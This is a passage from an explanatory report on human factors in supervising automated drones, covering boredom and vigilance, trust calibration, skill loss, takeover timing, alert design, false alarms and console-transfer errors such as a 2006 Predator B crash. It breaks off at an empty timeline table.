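Some drone work is much less busy than a two-hour session with two tasks a minute. In a master's thesis at MIT, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) deliberately gave people almost nothing to do for four hours. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were four hidden targets, with one becoming available to find each hour. Participants sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and an internet connection. Hart filmed them and had complete data for 30.

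The required work took up 1.87% of the operators' time, but they spent an average of 11.4% using the system because they gave themselves extra work, such as asking the software for new plans. This extra activity was associated with finding and destroying targets faster, but also with worse tracking, which the automation did best when left alone.

Hart used the video to classify attention as directed (watching or using the display and doing nothing else), divided (watching the display while doing something else, such as eating or talking) or distracted (not attending to the display). Directed attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. The table compares the whole group with the eight people who did best at finding and destroying targets.

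| | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 participants | 34% | 22% | 44% |
| Best performer | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2nd | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3rd | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4th | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5th | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6th | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7th | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8th | 41% | 23% | 36% |

The best performer, a 19-year-old student, hardly spoke and watched the display for most of the four hours. The runner-up spent about two hours in a heated political argument with his back to the screen, but turned round to check it about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with looked at a project on her laptop, and she did not finish among the top eight.

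Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, published results from what appears to be the same experiment and concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. Hart's figures don't support the stronger claim, reported by MIT News, that operators performed better with a little distraction. Across the group, people with more directed attention tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.37, just short of conventional statistical significance), and the top eight performers were distracted for 41% of the time on average, barely less than everyone else.

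A more cautious reading is that distraction did little harm when people kept returning to the screen. Whether they returned often enough depends on how much time they had to respond. At 42 evenly spaced looks an hour, or one every 86 seconds, an operator would see a silent change on the display after 43 seconds on average and 86 at most. That delay would use up less than a third of the time available in the headwind flight, but a drone beside a tower in a strong gust would have hit the wall by then.

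Low workload also made performance less predictable. The four-hour session produced both higher and lower scores than an earlier, much busier ten-minute version of the mission, and five of the 30 participants destroyed no hostile targets.

### Wandering thoughts

An operator can watch a display continuously while thinking about dinner. Researchers reviewing video would count this as directed attention, so they have to ask operators to find out what they are thinking about.

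In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) measured how often the minds of 16 airline pilots wandered in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly, or something unrelated. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20.0% of the time when the autopilot was flying. This fell to 11.7% when they steered by hand with guidance from the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and to 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. The questions probably brought pilots' minds back to the flight, so their thoughts may wander more on real flights.

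In another experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, pilots who did not interact with the automation tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the time the autopilot freed to plan ahead.

Mind wandering is hard to fit into the leading theory of vigilance, which treats monitoring as tiring work that uses up a limited supply of attention. That theory implies that an operator whose attention is failing needs a rest or less to do, but if thoughts wander because the task leaves attention unused, the operator needs more to do. Both explanations could hold at different times in one shift. The students in Wohleber and colleagues' study showed signs of each, since they rated their workload as low and still did worse after 45 minutes.

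### Complacency and trust

Complacency means checking automation less often than its reliability warrants. Gouraud and colleagues credit an experiment by Parasuraman with the first empirical evidence of it. People without flying experience used a simple flight simulator. When they monitored the engine gauges themselves, they detected over 70% of faults. When automation monitored the gauges while participants steered and managed fuel, participants caught far fewer of the faults that the automation missed. The effect disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

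The people who missed the faults were the busy ones, so boredom can't explain the misses. They had apparently moved their attention to the tasks that needed it. Eye-tracking studies fit this account, since operators look at the raw information less often when automation is handling it.

Checking a gauge less often isn't necessarily a mistake. If the gauge is wrong once a year, checking it every ten seconds wastes time, and an operator who checks it every ten minutes may miss a fault without being careless. A low detection rate alone therefore doesn't establish complacency. An experimenter has to work out how often checking was worthwhile and show that operators checked less often than that.

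Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Operators learn what it can do partly from experience, but experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose the delivery drone's range prediction fails on one flight in 1,000. An operator then has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing no failures in 300 flights. Operators who see none cannot tell from experience whether the prediction fails rarely or never.

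People can rely on automation too much or too little even when it fails often. Wohleber and colleagues found that students accepted too many of the software's recommendations at first, relative to its accuracy, and too few by the end. On the tank task, tired students relied on the software less, even when it was right 86.7% of the time. The researchers had expected them to rely on it more. Wohleber and colleagues suggest that judging a recommendation is itself a task, which tired people may drop by ignoring the recommendation.

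An acceptance rate is only a rough measure of calibration, as a small calculation shows. In the tank task, there were two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation gave the right one. If the software is right 60% of the time and a student accepts 60% of its recommendations at random, the student is right on

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of them. Accepting everything would have scored 60%. The student's acceptance rate matches the software's reliability perfectly and is of no use, because the student doesn't know which recommendations to reject.

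High trust sometimes helps a takeover and sometimes harms it, which may depend on where the trust comes from. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic experiments, rising trust went with slower responses to missed conflicts in one study and with more conflicts resolved in the next. Trust should help if it comes from knowing what the automation misses, but do harm if it comes only from a long run without failures.

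Operators' ratings of a system also depend on what they compare it with. The pilots with crewed flying experience who gave drone systems lower ratings in the survey by Grindley and colleagues may have been holding them to the standard of crewed aircraft. The survey did not measure how reliable the operators' drones were, so it can't show whether these pilots were better calibrated or merely more suspicious.

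### The feeling of being in control

People normally feel that they cause their own actions, which psychologists call the sense of agency. Some researchers think that losing this feeling contributes to operators being out of the loop. In a flight-simulator study by Berberian and colleagues, participants changed an aircraft's heading to avoid a collision while automation took over first choosing the heading, then entering it and finally engaging it. The more steps automation took over, the less participants felt that they had avoided the collision themselves.

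*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), however, found that automation can increase people's sense of control when they keep steering. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar while a computer secretly removed part of their error. They felt more in control with some help than with none, presumably because the cursor went where they wanted. The feeling began to decline only when the computer removed more than 90% of the error, and with full automation it was lower than with no help.

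Ueda and colleagues suggest that a small continuing contribution may be enough to preserve a person's sense of agency. That is a reason to keep operators' hands on the controls, but the feeling could also mislead them. Someone who feels in control because a computer is removing 90% of their errors can't tell how badly they would steer alone. Neither study tested what happened when the help stopped, so it is still a hypothesis that a weaker sense of agency leads to a worse takeover.

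### Which flying skills fade

Attention can recover within a shift, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. According to Bainbridge, a practised plant operator moves the process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time overshoots, corrects too far and sets the process swinging. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

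Casner and colleagues tested whether 16 airline pilots had lost their manual flying skills. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Eleven said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but only two also turned off the flight director. Even so, the pilots could still scan the instruments and steer by hand reasonably well. On the arrival and approach, their deviations from the assigned course, speed and height did not differ significantly between levels of automation.

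Pilots flew worst by hand when they combined manual and automatic control. In a missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away), they strayed more than 10 knots from 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand while the automatic throttle managed engine power, compared with 2 of 32 when they also controlled the power themselves. Speed and height errors also rose during the arrival. Casner and colleagues suspected that those errors arose because the automatic throttle, or pilots' understanding of it, causes problems when it isn't working together with the autopilot.

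Pilots had more serious difficulty with the thinking that the flight computer normally does for them. The researchers asked them to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer or its map. All 16 had learned this early in their careers but had not practised it recently. They could still tune a beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what came next and recognising failed instruments with the warnings switched off. Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

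In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept their hand-eye skills but had forgotten much of the procedure.

Both results are less reassuring about hand flying than they seem. Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before the pilots started using automation, so they could not measure how much skill each had lost. The pilots had also learned to fly by hand thoroughly before automation took over most of the work. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many drone operators already belong to a generation without that manual experience.

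For operators whose drones have no control stick, losing mental skills matters more than losing manual ones. In the headwind flight, the operator needs to work out that the battery won't last to the customer but will last back to the depot. If the software has always done this calculation, the operator may be slow to do it when the software is wrong.

### Does learning to fly by hand help a supervisor?

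If hand flying teaches people how an aircraft behaves, operators who learn it first should make better supervisors. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a test of this idea with three groups. One group learned to fly a drone by stick and another by waypoint, and each flew the test mission the way it had learned. The third group learned both methods and then flew the mission by waypoint.

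The mission was to fly through an earthquake-damaged reactor building, read a control panel and return. After reading the panel, participants heard an explosion and had to find a new way out. The researchers predicted that learning both methods would help in this emergency. The course teaching both was also planned to be the longest, because the waypoint-only group would skip the modules on navigation and emergency handling.

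The prediction failed. In *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, Kim (2018) reports that the waypoint-only group did better than the stick group, as expected, but the group with both kinds of training did surprisingly badly. In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues modelled the sequence of commands each person gave, apparently in the same experiment. They found that people who had learned both methods were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than those who had learned only to supervise.

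The two sets of habits may have interfered with each other, or people who split their training between two interfaces may have learned neither well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It was also small, with 36 participants planned, and Zhou and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in mission success between the waypoint and stick interfaces.

These results count against assuming that hours of stick flying will make someone better at a job done entirely by waypoint, but they don't show that manual skill is useless to a supervisor. The participants were beginners with a few hours' training, while Casner and colleagues' pilots had decades of experience. Also, nobody in the group that learned both methods had to take over by stick, which is when manual training would be most likely to help.

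### What experienced supervisors do differently

Experience with the particular machine seems more useful. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. The robot ran into trouble at points the researchers had chosen, and the supervisor could help once per mission by placing a waypoint.

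Novices stepped in earlier, typically when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. More experienced people waited because they knew that the robot often freed itself. The robot explored more of the tunnels after intermediate or experienced supervisors intervened than when left alone, but novices' interventions produced no statistically significant gain. In one of the four tunnel systems, the robot did better alone than with help.

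Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as experts, who averaged 6.8. Intermediate participants averaged 4.2, perhaps because they knew enough to recognise what they didn't understand. An operator's own confidence is therefore a poor way to judge whether they are ready to supervise alone.

The differences between groups are less certain than they appear from Jiang and colleagues' statistics. Only five of the 27 participants were experienced, and eight gave no usable confidence rating. Judging from the degrees of freedom, the timing analysis also treated each person's four missions as if they came from four different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

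Companies can't always hire operators who already know their machines, and some researchers have studied video gamers as an alternative. *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which experienced pilots landed a simulated drone no better than experienced gamers, and gamers were better at responding to many threats at once. But in Hart's four-hour study, where little happened, people who played video games more than once a week were worse at destroying hostile targets. Hart suggests that they were used to constant stimulation. A company that selects operators with a fast, exciting test may therefore choose people badly suited to slow shifts.

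### Weighing the remedies

Bainbridge's first suggestion for preserving skill was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them simulator practice if that was impractical. Casner and colleagues' findings suggest that operators should practise the thinking at least as much as the steering. The delivery drone's operators could estimate the remaining range before the software shows its prediction. This takes a few seconds, exercises the skill they would need in a takeover, and gives them a regular chance to notice when the software is wrong. The Duke results suggest that operators should practise with the same controls they would use in a takeover.

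Operators can practise handling failures in a simulator, where they can see more failures in an afternoon than in years of work. But instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She thought heavily practised responses could give operators more time in slower failures, but a failure that unfolds within a few seconds needs a reliable automated response. She advised against making the real automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

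All this practice costs money, and Bainbridge noted that the most successful automation may need the most training, because operators get so little practice controlling it at work. Automation can also increase staffing. In the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018), Kathy Abbott of the US Federal Aviation Administration recalled that when the US Navy tried to make its littoral combat ships more autonomous, the ships needed more staff than planned, and more senior ones.

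Shorter watches are one response to declining attention. Wohleber and colleagues' results would suggest a break after about 45 minutes for tasks like the one they studied, though they did not compare watches of different lengths. But each change of operator brings in someone who doesn't know the flights. If the new operator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, they will spend a third of a 45-minute watch catching up unless they arrive early. Shorter watches therefore suit simple flights better than complicated ones.

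Giving operators something else to do may relieve boredom, but in Parasuraman's experiment participants missed the automation's failures when they had other tasks and not when they were only supervising. An extra task should therefore draw attention towards the flight. Wohleber and colleagues cite a drone experiment in which people watching for threats showed no decline in vigilance when they could also destroy the ones they found.

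Alerts can bring back an operator's attention after it has wandered. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), each participant completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. A company could offer alerts only to the operators who need them, if it can identify those operators.

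A simpler way to keep operators attentive is to have them record the battery level and ground speed at regular intervals. Control rooms have long used logs for this purpose, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

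## Taking control back: from the alert to the right action

When the automation detects a problem, it sends a takeover request. The operator then has to notice the request, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out, so most of the takeover happens after the operator notices the alert. An operator can respond quickly but badly, for example by seeing the headwind message at once, mistaking it for a motor fault and landing the drone on a main road.

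An obstacle can leave far less time for all of this than the headwind did.

### Fifteen seconds to avoid a crane

Suppose that on another delivery the same drone has a tailwind of 5 metres per second, which raises its ground speed to 20 metres per second. Its sensors detect a crane 300 metres ahead that isn't on the map, and the software can't find a way round it. The drone will reach the crane in 300 ÷ 20 = 15 seconds. The table uses invented figures to show how a takeover might use that time.

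| Step | Seconds | Distance left to the crane |
|---|---|---|
| The radio link carries the alert down and the command back | 1 | 280 m |
| The operator notices the alert | 3 | 220 m |
| The operator works out what is wrong | 5 | 120 m |
| The operator chooses a response | 3 | 60 m |
| The drone swerves clear | 2 | 20 m |

The takeover succeeds with one second to spare, but the operator can't start until the software sends the request. If the software first spends two seconds confirming that the crane is real, the operator has 13 seconds for a job that takes 14.

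The margin is even thinner if the times for noticing, diagnosing and choosing are averages. Suppose they vary independently from one takeover to the next, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1 seconds. The total then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 2² + 1²), or about 2.4 seconds. If the totals follow a normal distribution, about a third of takeovers will take longer than 15 seconds, and the drone will hit the crane. To cut that to one in 20, the drone would have to alert the operator 18 seconds ahead, so it would have to detect the crane from 360 metres. This also assumes that the operator is free to respond, but someone watching several drones may be busy with another.

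### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about such cars and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify that input as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

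In a 2019 meta-analysis, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but individual study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The times are also skewed, with some drivers needing far longer than the average. A designer who plans for the average driver will therefore leave many people without enough time.

Drivers take over faster when they have less time, but they then drive worse. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given 5 seconds took over in 2.10 seconds on average, while those given 7 took 2.89 seconds and drove better afterward. Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more to think about. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic, while a phone conversation in light traffic added only 0.18 seconds.

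Liang and colleagues propose setting the time budget by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time:

time budget = takeover time + buffer.

The buffer covers everything after the first input, such as steering round the obstacle and steadying the car. They average ten studies to get a takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds, and suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. By that standard, the crane's buffer is far too short, because the operator's command takes effect after 12 seconds, leaving only 3.

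However, the six-second average buffer has a weak basis. It comes from subtracting the takeover times in each study from the time budget that study recommended. Of the 11 studies Liang and colleagues list, eight recommended the longest budget they tested or a longer one. The average therefore depends partly on which budgets researchers happened to try.

Liang and colleagues also expect takeovers to get worse if the time budget is too long. They sketch an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time, peak and then slowly decline. So far this is a hypothesis without measured values. They expect the decline to be mostly in comfort and efficiency, since safety seems to level off, but they also warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

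These times probably don't apply to drones. They don't even transfer reliably from simulators to real cars. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Drone takeovers are likely to take longer, because the operator lacks a driver's direct controls and may have to find the right aircraft on a screen and decide whether to climb, turn or land. The wide variation between people and the tendency to respond faster but less well under time pressure seem more likely to apply to drones.

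### Missing the obstacle and hitting something else

A first input shows that a driver has started to act, but not that the action is right. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had 113 drivers read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary one. The drivers had eight seconds to avoid it, while two faster cars came up behind them in the next lane.

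Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, and most of them hit the first of the faster cars, not the stationary vehicle that had triggered the request. Of the 63 who didn't crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and changed lanes behind both cars, and 22 merged between them.

Swerving into the next lane avoids the obstacle, but it is safe only if the driver knows what is already there. The first fast car entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request, so anyone who checked the mirror later than that would have missed it. Drivers who avoided a crash could place more of the surrounding vehicles on a diagram afterwards. This suggests they had understood the situation better, although crashing might also have disturbed the other drivers' memory. The researchers chose this scenario because about half the drivers in an earlier study had crashed in it, so the 44% crash rate is weak evidence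 of how often drivers would crash on ordinary roads.

A smaller experiment used equipment more like a drone control station. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, had 15 people drive a simulated car from the console of a surgical robot. They had to put their heads inside the console to see its screen. Participants typed a text message outside the console until an alarm sounded, three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. The alarm was false in some cases, and in others the pedestrian had stepped into the road.

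Participants took an average of 2.82 seconds to take over when they crashed and 2.70 seconds when they didn't, and takeover time was not significantly related to crashing. Participants who could answer more questions about their surroundings crashed less in the last two of the four scenarios, but across all four the relationship was weak and not significant (p = 0.078). With only 15 people, the experiment can't establish that awareness matters more than speed, though its results are in the same direction as the larger experiment's.

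### Putting the reason in the alert

Diagnosis takes the most time in the crane example, and a designer might shorten it by including the reason in the alert. Gundappa, Ellsiepen and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this online with 400 people, who didn't need experience flying drones. Each person watched ten videos from a simulated drone, with icons around the edge showing information such as its height, battery and distance to obstacles. After 20 to 30 seconds of automated flight, the drone met a problem and a ten-second alert began. The video then stopped, and participants had seven seconds to choose from a menu of six responses: up, down, left, right or one of two landing options.

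In one scenario, strong wind at high altitude made the drone unstable while the camera showed a mountain ahead. An operator who saw only the mountain might climb to clear it, but the drone needed to descend out of the wind.

The researchers compared five alert designs, with 80 people using each. The simplest beeped at the start and end of the alert. The second highlighted the relevant icons in yellow. In the other three, a synthetic voice also gave the reason, such as "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."

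Participants chose correctly 48.7% of the time with beeps alone, 51.3% with highlighted icons, and 57.3% with icons and full spoken sentences. They took about three seconds to choose with each of these designs, so the spoken reason improved their choices but not their speed. No group heard the voice without seeing highlighted icons, so the experiment can't show whether speech alone would have worked as well.

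Another group heard fragments such as "Strong wind! High altitude!", which took 2.1 seconds to say instead of 3.2. They didn't choose any faster, and they made slightly fewer correct choices, though the difference was not significant. But short messages had little chance to save time in this test, because everyone had to wait for the ten-second alert to end before choosing. In the crane example, the 1.1 seconds saved is more than the whole margin. The last design highlighted each icon only when the voice mentioned it, which didn't help either.

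### Seeing the problem and still choosing wrongly

Gundappa and colleagues found seven scenarios in which understanding the alert didn't lead people to the right choice. In five, the drone had a damaged propeller or camera and an obstacle in its path. Many participants chose to land, even though an icon showed that the drone couldn't land where it was. In the other two, participants misunderstood the landing options or couldn't tell how much battery the drone would need to reach a landing site.

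The researchers excluded these seven scenarios from their later analyses, including the tests of statistical significance. The last column of the table shows roughly how people did in those scenarios, calculated from the other two columns.

| Alert | All 20 scenarios | 13 scenarios kept | 7 scenarios excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Beep and highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% | 41.0% |
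| Beep, icons and spoken sentence | 57.3% | 67.6% | 38.2% |

In the excluded scenarios, people apparently did worse when the alert gave more information. The size of the drop is uncertain because Gundappa and colleagues report exactly the same figure for beeps before and after the exclusions, which may be a mistake. Still, the pattern fits their explanation that the alert drew attention to the damaged propeller, which made landing seem sensible, but not to the icon showing that the drone couldn't land there.

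The exclusions were reasonable for testing whether people understand an alert. They are a problem for judging whether the alert produces a good takeover, because they remove the most worrying cases and more than double the apparent benefit of speech over beeps, from 8.6 percentage points to 18.9. Gundappa and colleagues decline to interpret the size of the effect because their scenarios don't represent real drone flights.

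They suggest that an alert should also highlight information about the available responses. In the propeller scenario, a voice could add that there is nowhere to land. Several participants wanted the alert to include a hint about the solution, but a hint would be a recommendation, and earlier experiments suggest that people find it harder to recover from a wrong recommendation than from wrong information.

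Choosing from a menu is also very different from flying, and could be easier than a real takeover. The menu always included at least one correct response, which a real operator would have to think of. Participants didn't have to enter a command, judge how far to descend or check that the drone had responded. They had no other task and had been watching for less than a minute, so they were hardly out of the loop. But they could choose only once, whereas a real operator who climbs and sees the drone shaking harder can change their mind. Real operators would also have much more training than a set of instructions and a demonstration video. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how alerts compare than about how often operators would handle a takeover correctly.

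### What pilots do before they know the cause

Grindley and colleagues interviewed nine pilots, who described taking control of real drones without a menu of options to choose from. The pilots often noticed a problem because the aircraft did something they didn't expect, such as descending when it should have stayed level. Some problems grew slowly without reaching the threshold for a warning. One pilot recalled an incident in which the warning the crew expected never came.

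When the system did give a warning, pilots had to work out whether the aircraft or one of its sensors was at fault. One described wondering, "What's lying to me? What's not lying to me?" If an airspeed sensor wrongly shows that a drone is flying too slowly, speeding up might push the drone beyond its safe limit.

Pilots sometimes acted before they had finished diagnosing the problem. One who doubted the data reaching the automation made the drone fly faster for some protection against a stall, which can happen when a fixed-wing aircraft flies too slowly. An action like this can give the pilot more time to find the cause if it is safe under most of the likely explanations. The operator of the delivery drone could similarly stop short of the crane and hover while working out a way round.

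In other cases, the best response was to leave the automation alone. One pilot said an automatic speed or height hold can seem to do the opposite of what the pilot asked, so the pilot feels an urge to take control until they realise what it is doing. Another was content to let a protection feature work "rather than completely take control back and panic". That restraint would be scored as a failure in an experiment that rates every takeover by how quickly the operator intervenes.

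These accounts can't show how often either strategy works, because the interviews left out crashes. They would not include a pilot who sped up and lost the aircraft, or one who trusted the protection feature for too long. The pilots also worked in crews, and more than half flew the Reaper, a large military drone. They had colleagues to help diagnose the problem, and often more time. As one pilot pointed out, a fixed-wing drone can still glide if it loses its engine, while a multirotor that loses a rotor may be lost.

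### Early alerts and false alarms

Alerting the operator to the crane at 600 metres would give them 30 seconds instead of 15, but from further away the software is less certain what it has detected, and the drone may turn before it gets there. The designer has to decide how likely a problem must be before the alert sounds. Lowering this threshold brings earlier alerts and fewer misses, but more false alarms.

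False alarms easily outnumber real ones when real problems are rare. Suppose 10 flights in 1,000 have an obstacle in the way. With the alert set to sound at 300 metres, the software detects 9 of the 10 and gives false alarms on 10 other flights, so 9 alerts in 19, or 47%, are real. At 600 metres, it still detects 9 but gives 50 false alarms, so only 9 alerts in 59, or 15%, are real. The 600-metre setting gives the operator twice as long to respond but much less reason to believe the alert.

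In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for camouflaged objects on the way and watched gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no alerts for these failures and some had perfect alerts. The rest had alerts that were right 60% of the time, with either three false alarms and one miss or three misses and one false alarm.

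When the pilots weren't busy, they detected every failure, and those with alerts responded within about three seconds on average. The differences appeared when a failure occurred during a target inspection.

| Alerts | Failures detected | Average response time | Average time to first look at the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s |
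| Mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s |

Pilots whose alert system was prone to false alarms took 11.5 seconds longer to look at the gauges than pilots with perfect alerts. They then spent about 7 seconds longer checking the gauges before responding. In the crane example, the drone would have crashed before an operator this slow looked. Pilots whose system tended to miss failures looked as promptly as those with perfect alerts, because an alert from their system usually meant a real failure.

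It took only three false alarms to produce this delay, but the researchers had told the pilots in advance what kind of error to expect, so the delay may reflect the warning as much as the pilots' experience. Each group also had only about ten pilots, and the figures for pilots without alerts are hard to reconcile, since their average first look came later than their average response. The comparison between the two kinds of faulty alert is more reliable, because false alarms did significantly more harm to both detection and speed.

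### Whether misses or false alarms do more harm

Wickens and colleagues explain their results using Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, and reliance, which means assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. False alarms should weaken compliance, so that operators respond slowly or not at all. Misses should weaken reliance, so that operators keep checking the gauges themselves and have less attention for other work.

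In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) studied unreliable alerts in two drone simulations with 32 and 24 participants. Participants handled system failures worse when the alerts gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when the alerts missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

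If so, a designer could choose which kind of harm to accept. But Wickens and colleagues had already found signs that false alarms cause both kinds. During quiet periods, pilots with perfect alerts spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges. Pilots who expected false alarms spent 11.3%, close to the 13.0% spent by pilots with no alerts. The pilots who expected false alarms had stopped trusting the system both when it gave a warning and when it was silent, although it rarely missed a failure.

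*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this more thoroughly with 32 students, who used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge. In 80 trials, one group's alerts gave 32 false alarms and another's missed 32 failures. False alarms again hurt performance more. Students who had them were worse at detecting failures than students whose alerts missed most failures or students with no alerts. They also followed the target less accurately than students with perfect alerts, even in trials with no failure and no alarm.

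This wasn't a drone task, and the researchers deliberately made the gauge hard to read. False alarms probably do less harm when an operator can check them at a glance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts in aviation, supports a low threshold. In that study, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy, while systems prone to misses hurt performance. For the crane, a miss may mean losing the drone, while a false alarm takes up a few seconds of an operator's time, so a designer can accept many false alarms for each miss they prevent, as long as operators don't start to ignore the real ones.

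Operators can also do harm by responding to a false alarm. In the driving experiment by Levendovics and colleagues, crashes became more common in the second scenario, when the alarm was false and another car was approaching. The pedestrian was safe on the pavement, so these drivers would have been better off doing nothing. A drone operator who swerves unnecessarily could similarly create a new danger.

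Even an accurate alert can make people less likely to notice a problem themselves. AeroSafety World (2012) described a drone-simulator study in which the automatic heading control failed and the aircraft drifted off course before any warning appeared. A significant proportion of the pilots noticed the drift and responded early, but only in the condition without a warning sound. The other pilots may have been waiting for the sound.

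Giving two alerts is one way to ease the conflict between early alerts and reliable ones. In driving experiments that Gundappa and colleagues review, people braked sooner after a takeover request if a sound had warned them 20 seconds before the request. Drivers in another study preferred to hear the reason 30 seconds before the danger and get the request 15 seconds before it. For the delivery drone, this would mean marking the crane on the map at 600 metres and asking the operator to take control at 300. After a false alarm at 600 metres, the operator would only have to glance at the map, not take control, although after enough false alarms the operator may stop looking.

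## Errors in the transfer itself: wrong modes, mismatched controls and lost links

An operator who is alert, understands the alarm and chooses a sensible response can still lose the drone because of how control is transferred. Suppose a delivery drone's operator moves to a spare console because a screen has frozen. If the throttle there is set to zero, the operator may unintentionally cut the drone's power as soon as that console takes control.

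Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, asked 23 drone pilots, in groups of two or three, to recall hazardous situations and errors. The pilots described 90 incidents, two-thirds of them in aircraft weighing between 2,000 and 15,000 pounds. They mentioned accidental transfers of control to another station, mode errors, and outdated plans for a lost link. The pilots chose which incidents to describe, so the study can't show how common these errors are. Accident investigators have reconstructed several such errors second by second.

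### A lever with two jobs

One of those pilots was testing a transfer between two stations before take-off. The first station had the engine at idle and the parking brake on. The second had the brake off and the power at 80%, so when it took over, the engine revved up and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

On 25 April 2006, a similar mismatch in flight caused a Predator B, a large US Customs and Border Protection surveillance drone, to crash near Nogales, Arizona. The account below follows the *Brief of Accident* (2007) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

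The control room had two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the drone from console 1 while a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from console 2. Each console had a "condition lever". On the console flying the drone, pushing the lever forward let fuel into the engine, and the middle position shut the fuel off. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle, which locked the iris. If control of the drone moved to console 2 with the lever still in the middle, the engine's fuel would be shut off.

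Before the flight, console 1 couldn't connect to the drone, so a technician, on the manufacturer's advice, swapped the main processor cards between the consoles. Both then connected, and the drone took off almost two hours late. The accident pilot flew from 19:00 to 21:00, rested while a colleague flew, and took over again at 03:00 after a briefing he described as normal. About half an hour later, the data on console 1 froze.

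The checklist for switching consoles had five settings to verify: the stability system had to be on, the ignition had to be "hot", and the condition, speed and power levers had to match those on the other console. It also called for a pilot in each seat. The pilot checked the stability system and the ignition, but he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist or match the levers. The agent had left the room. The agency's procedures assigned the technician to help with the checklist, but he didn't.

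| Time | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
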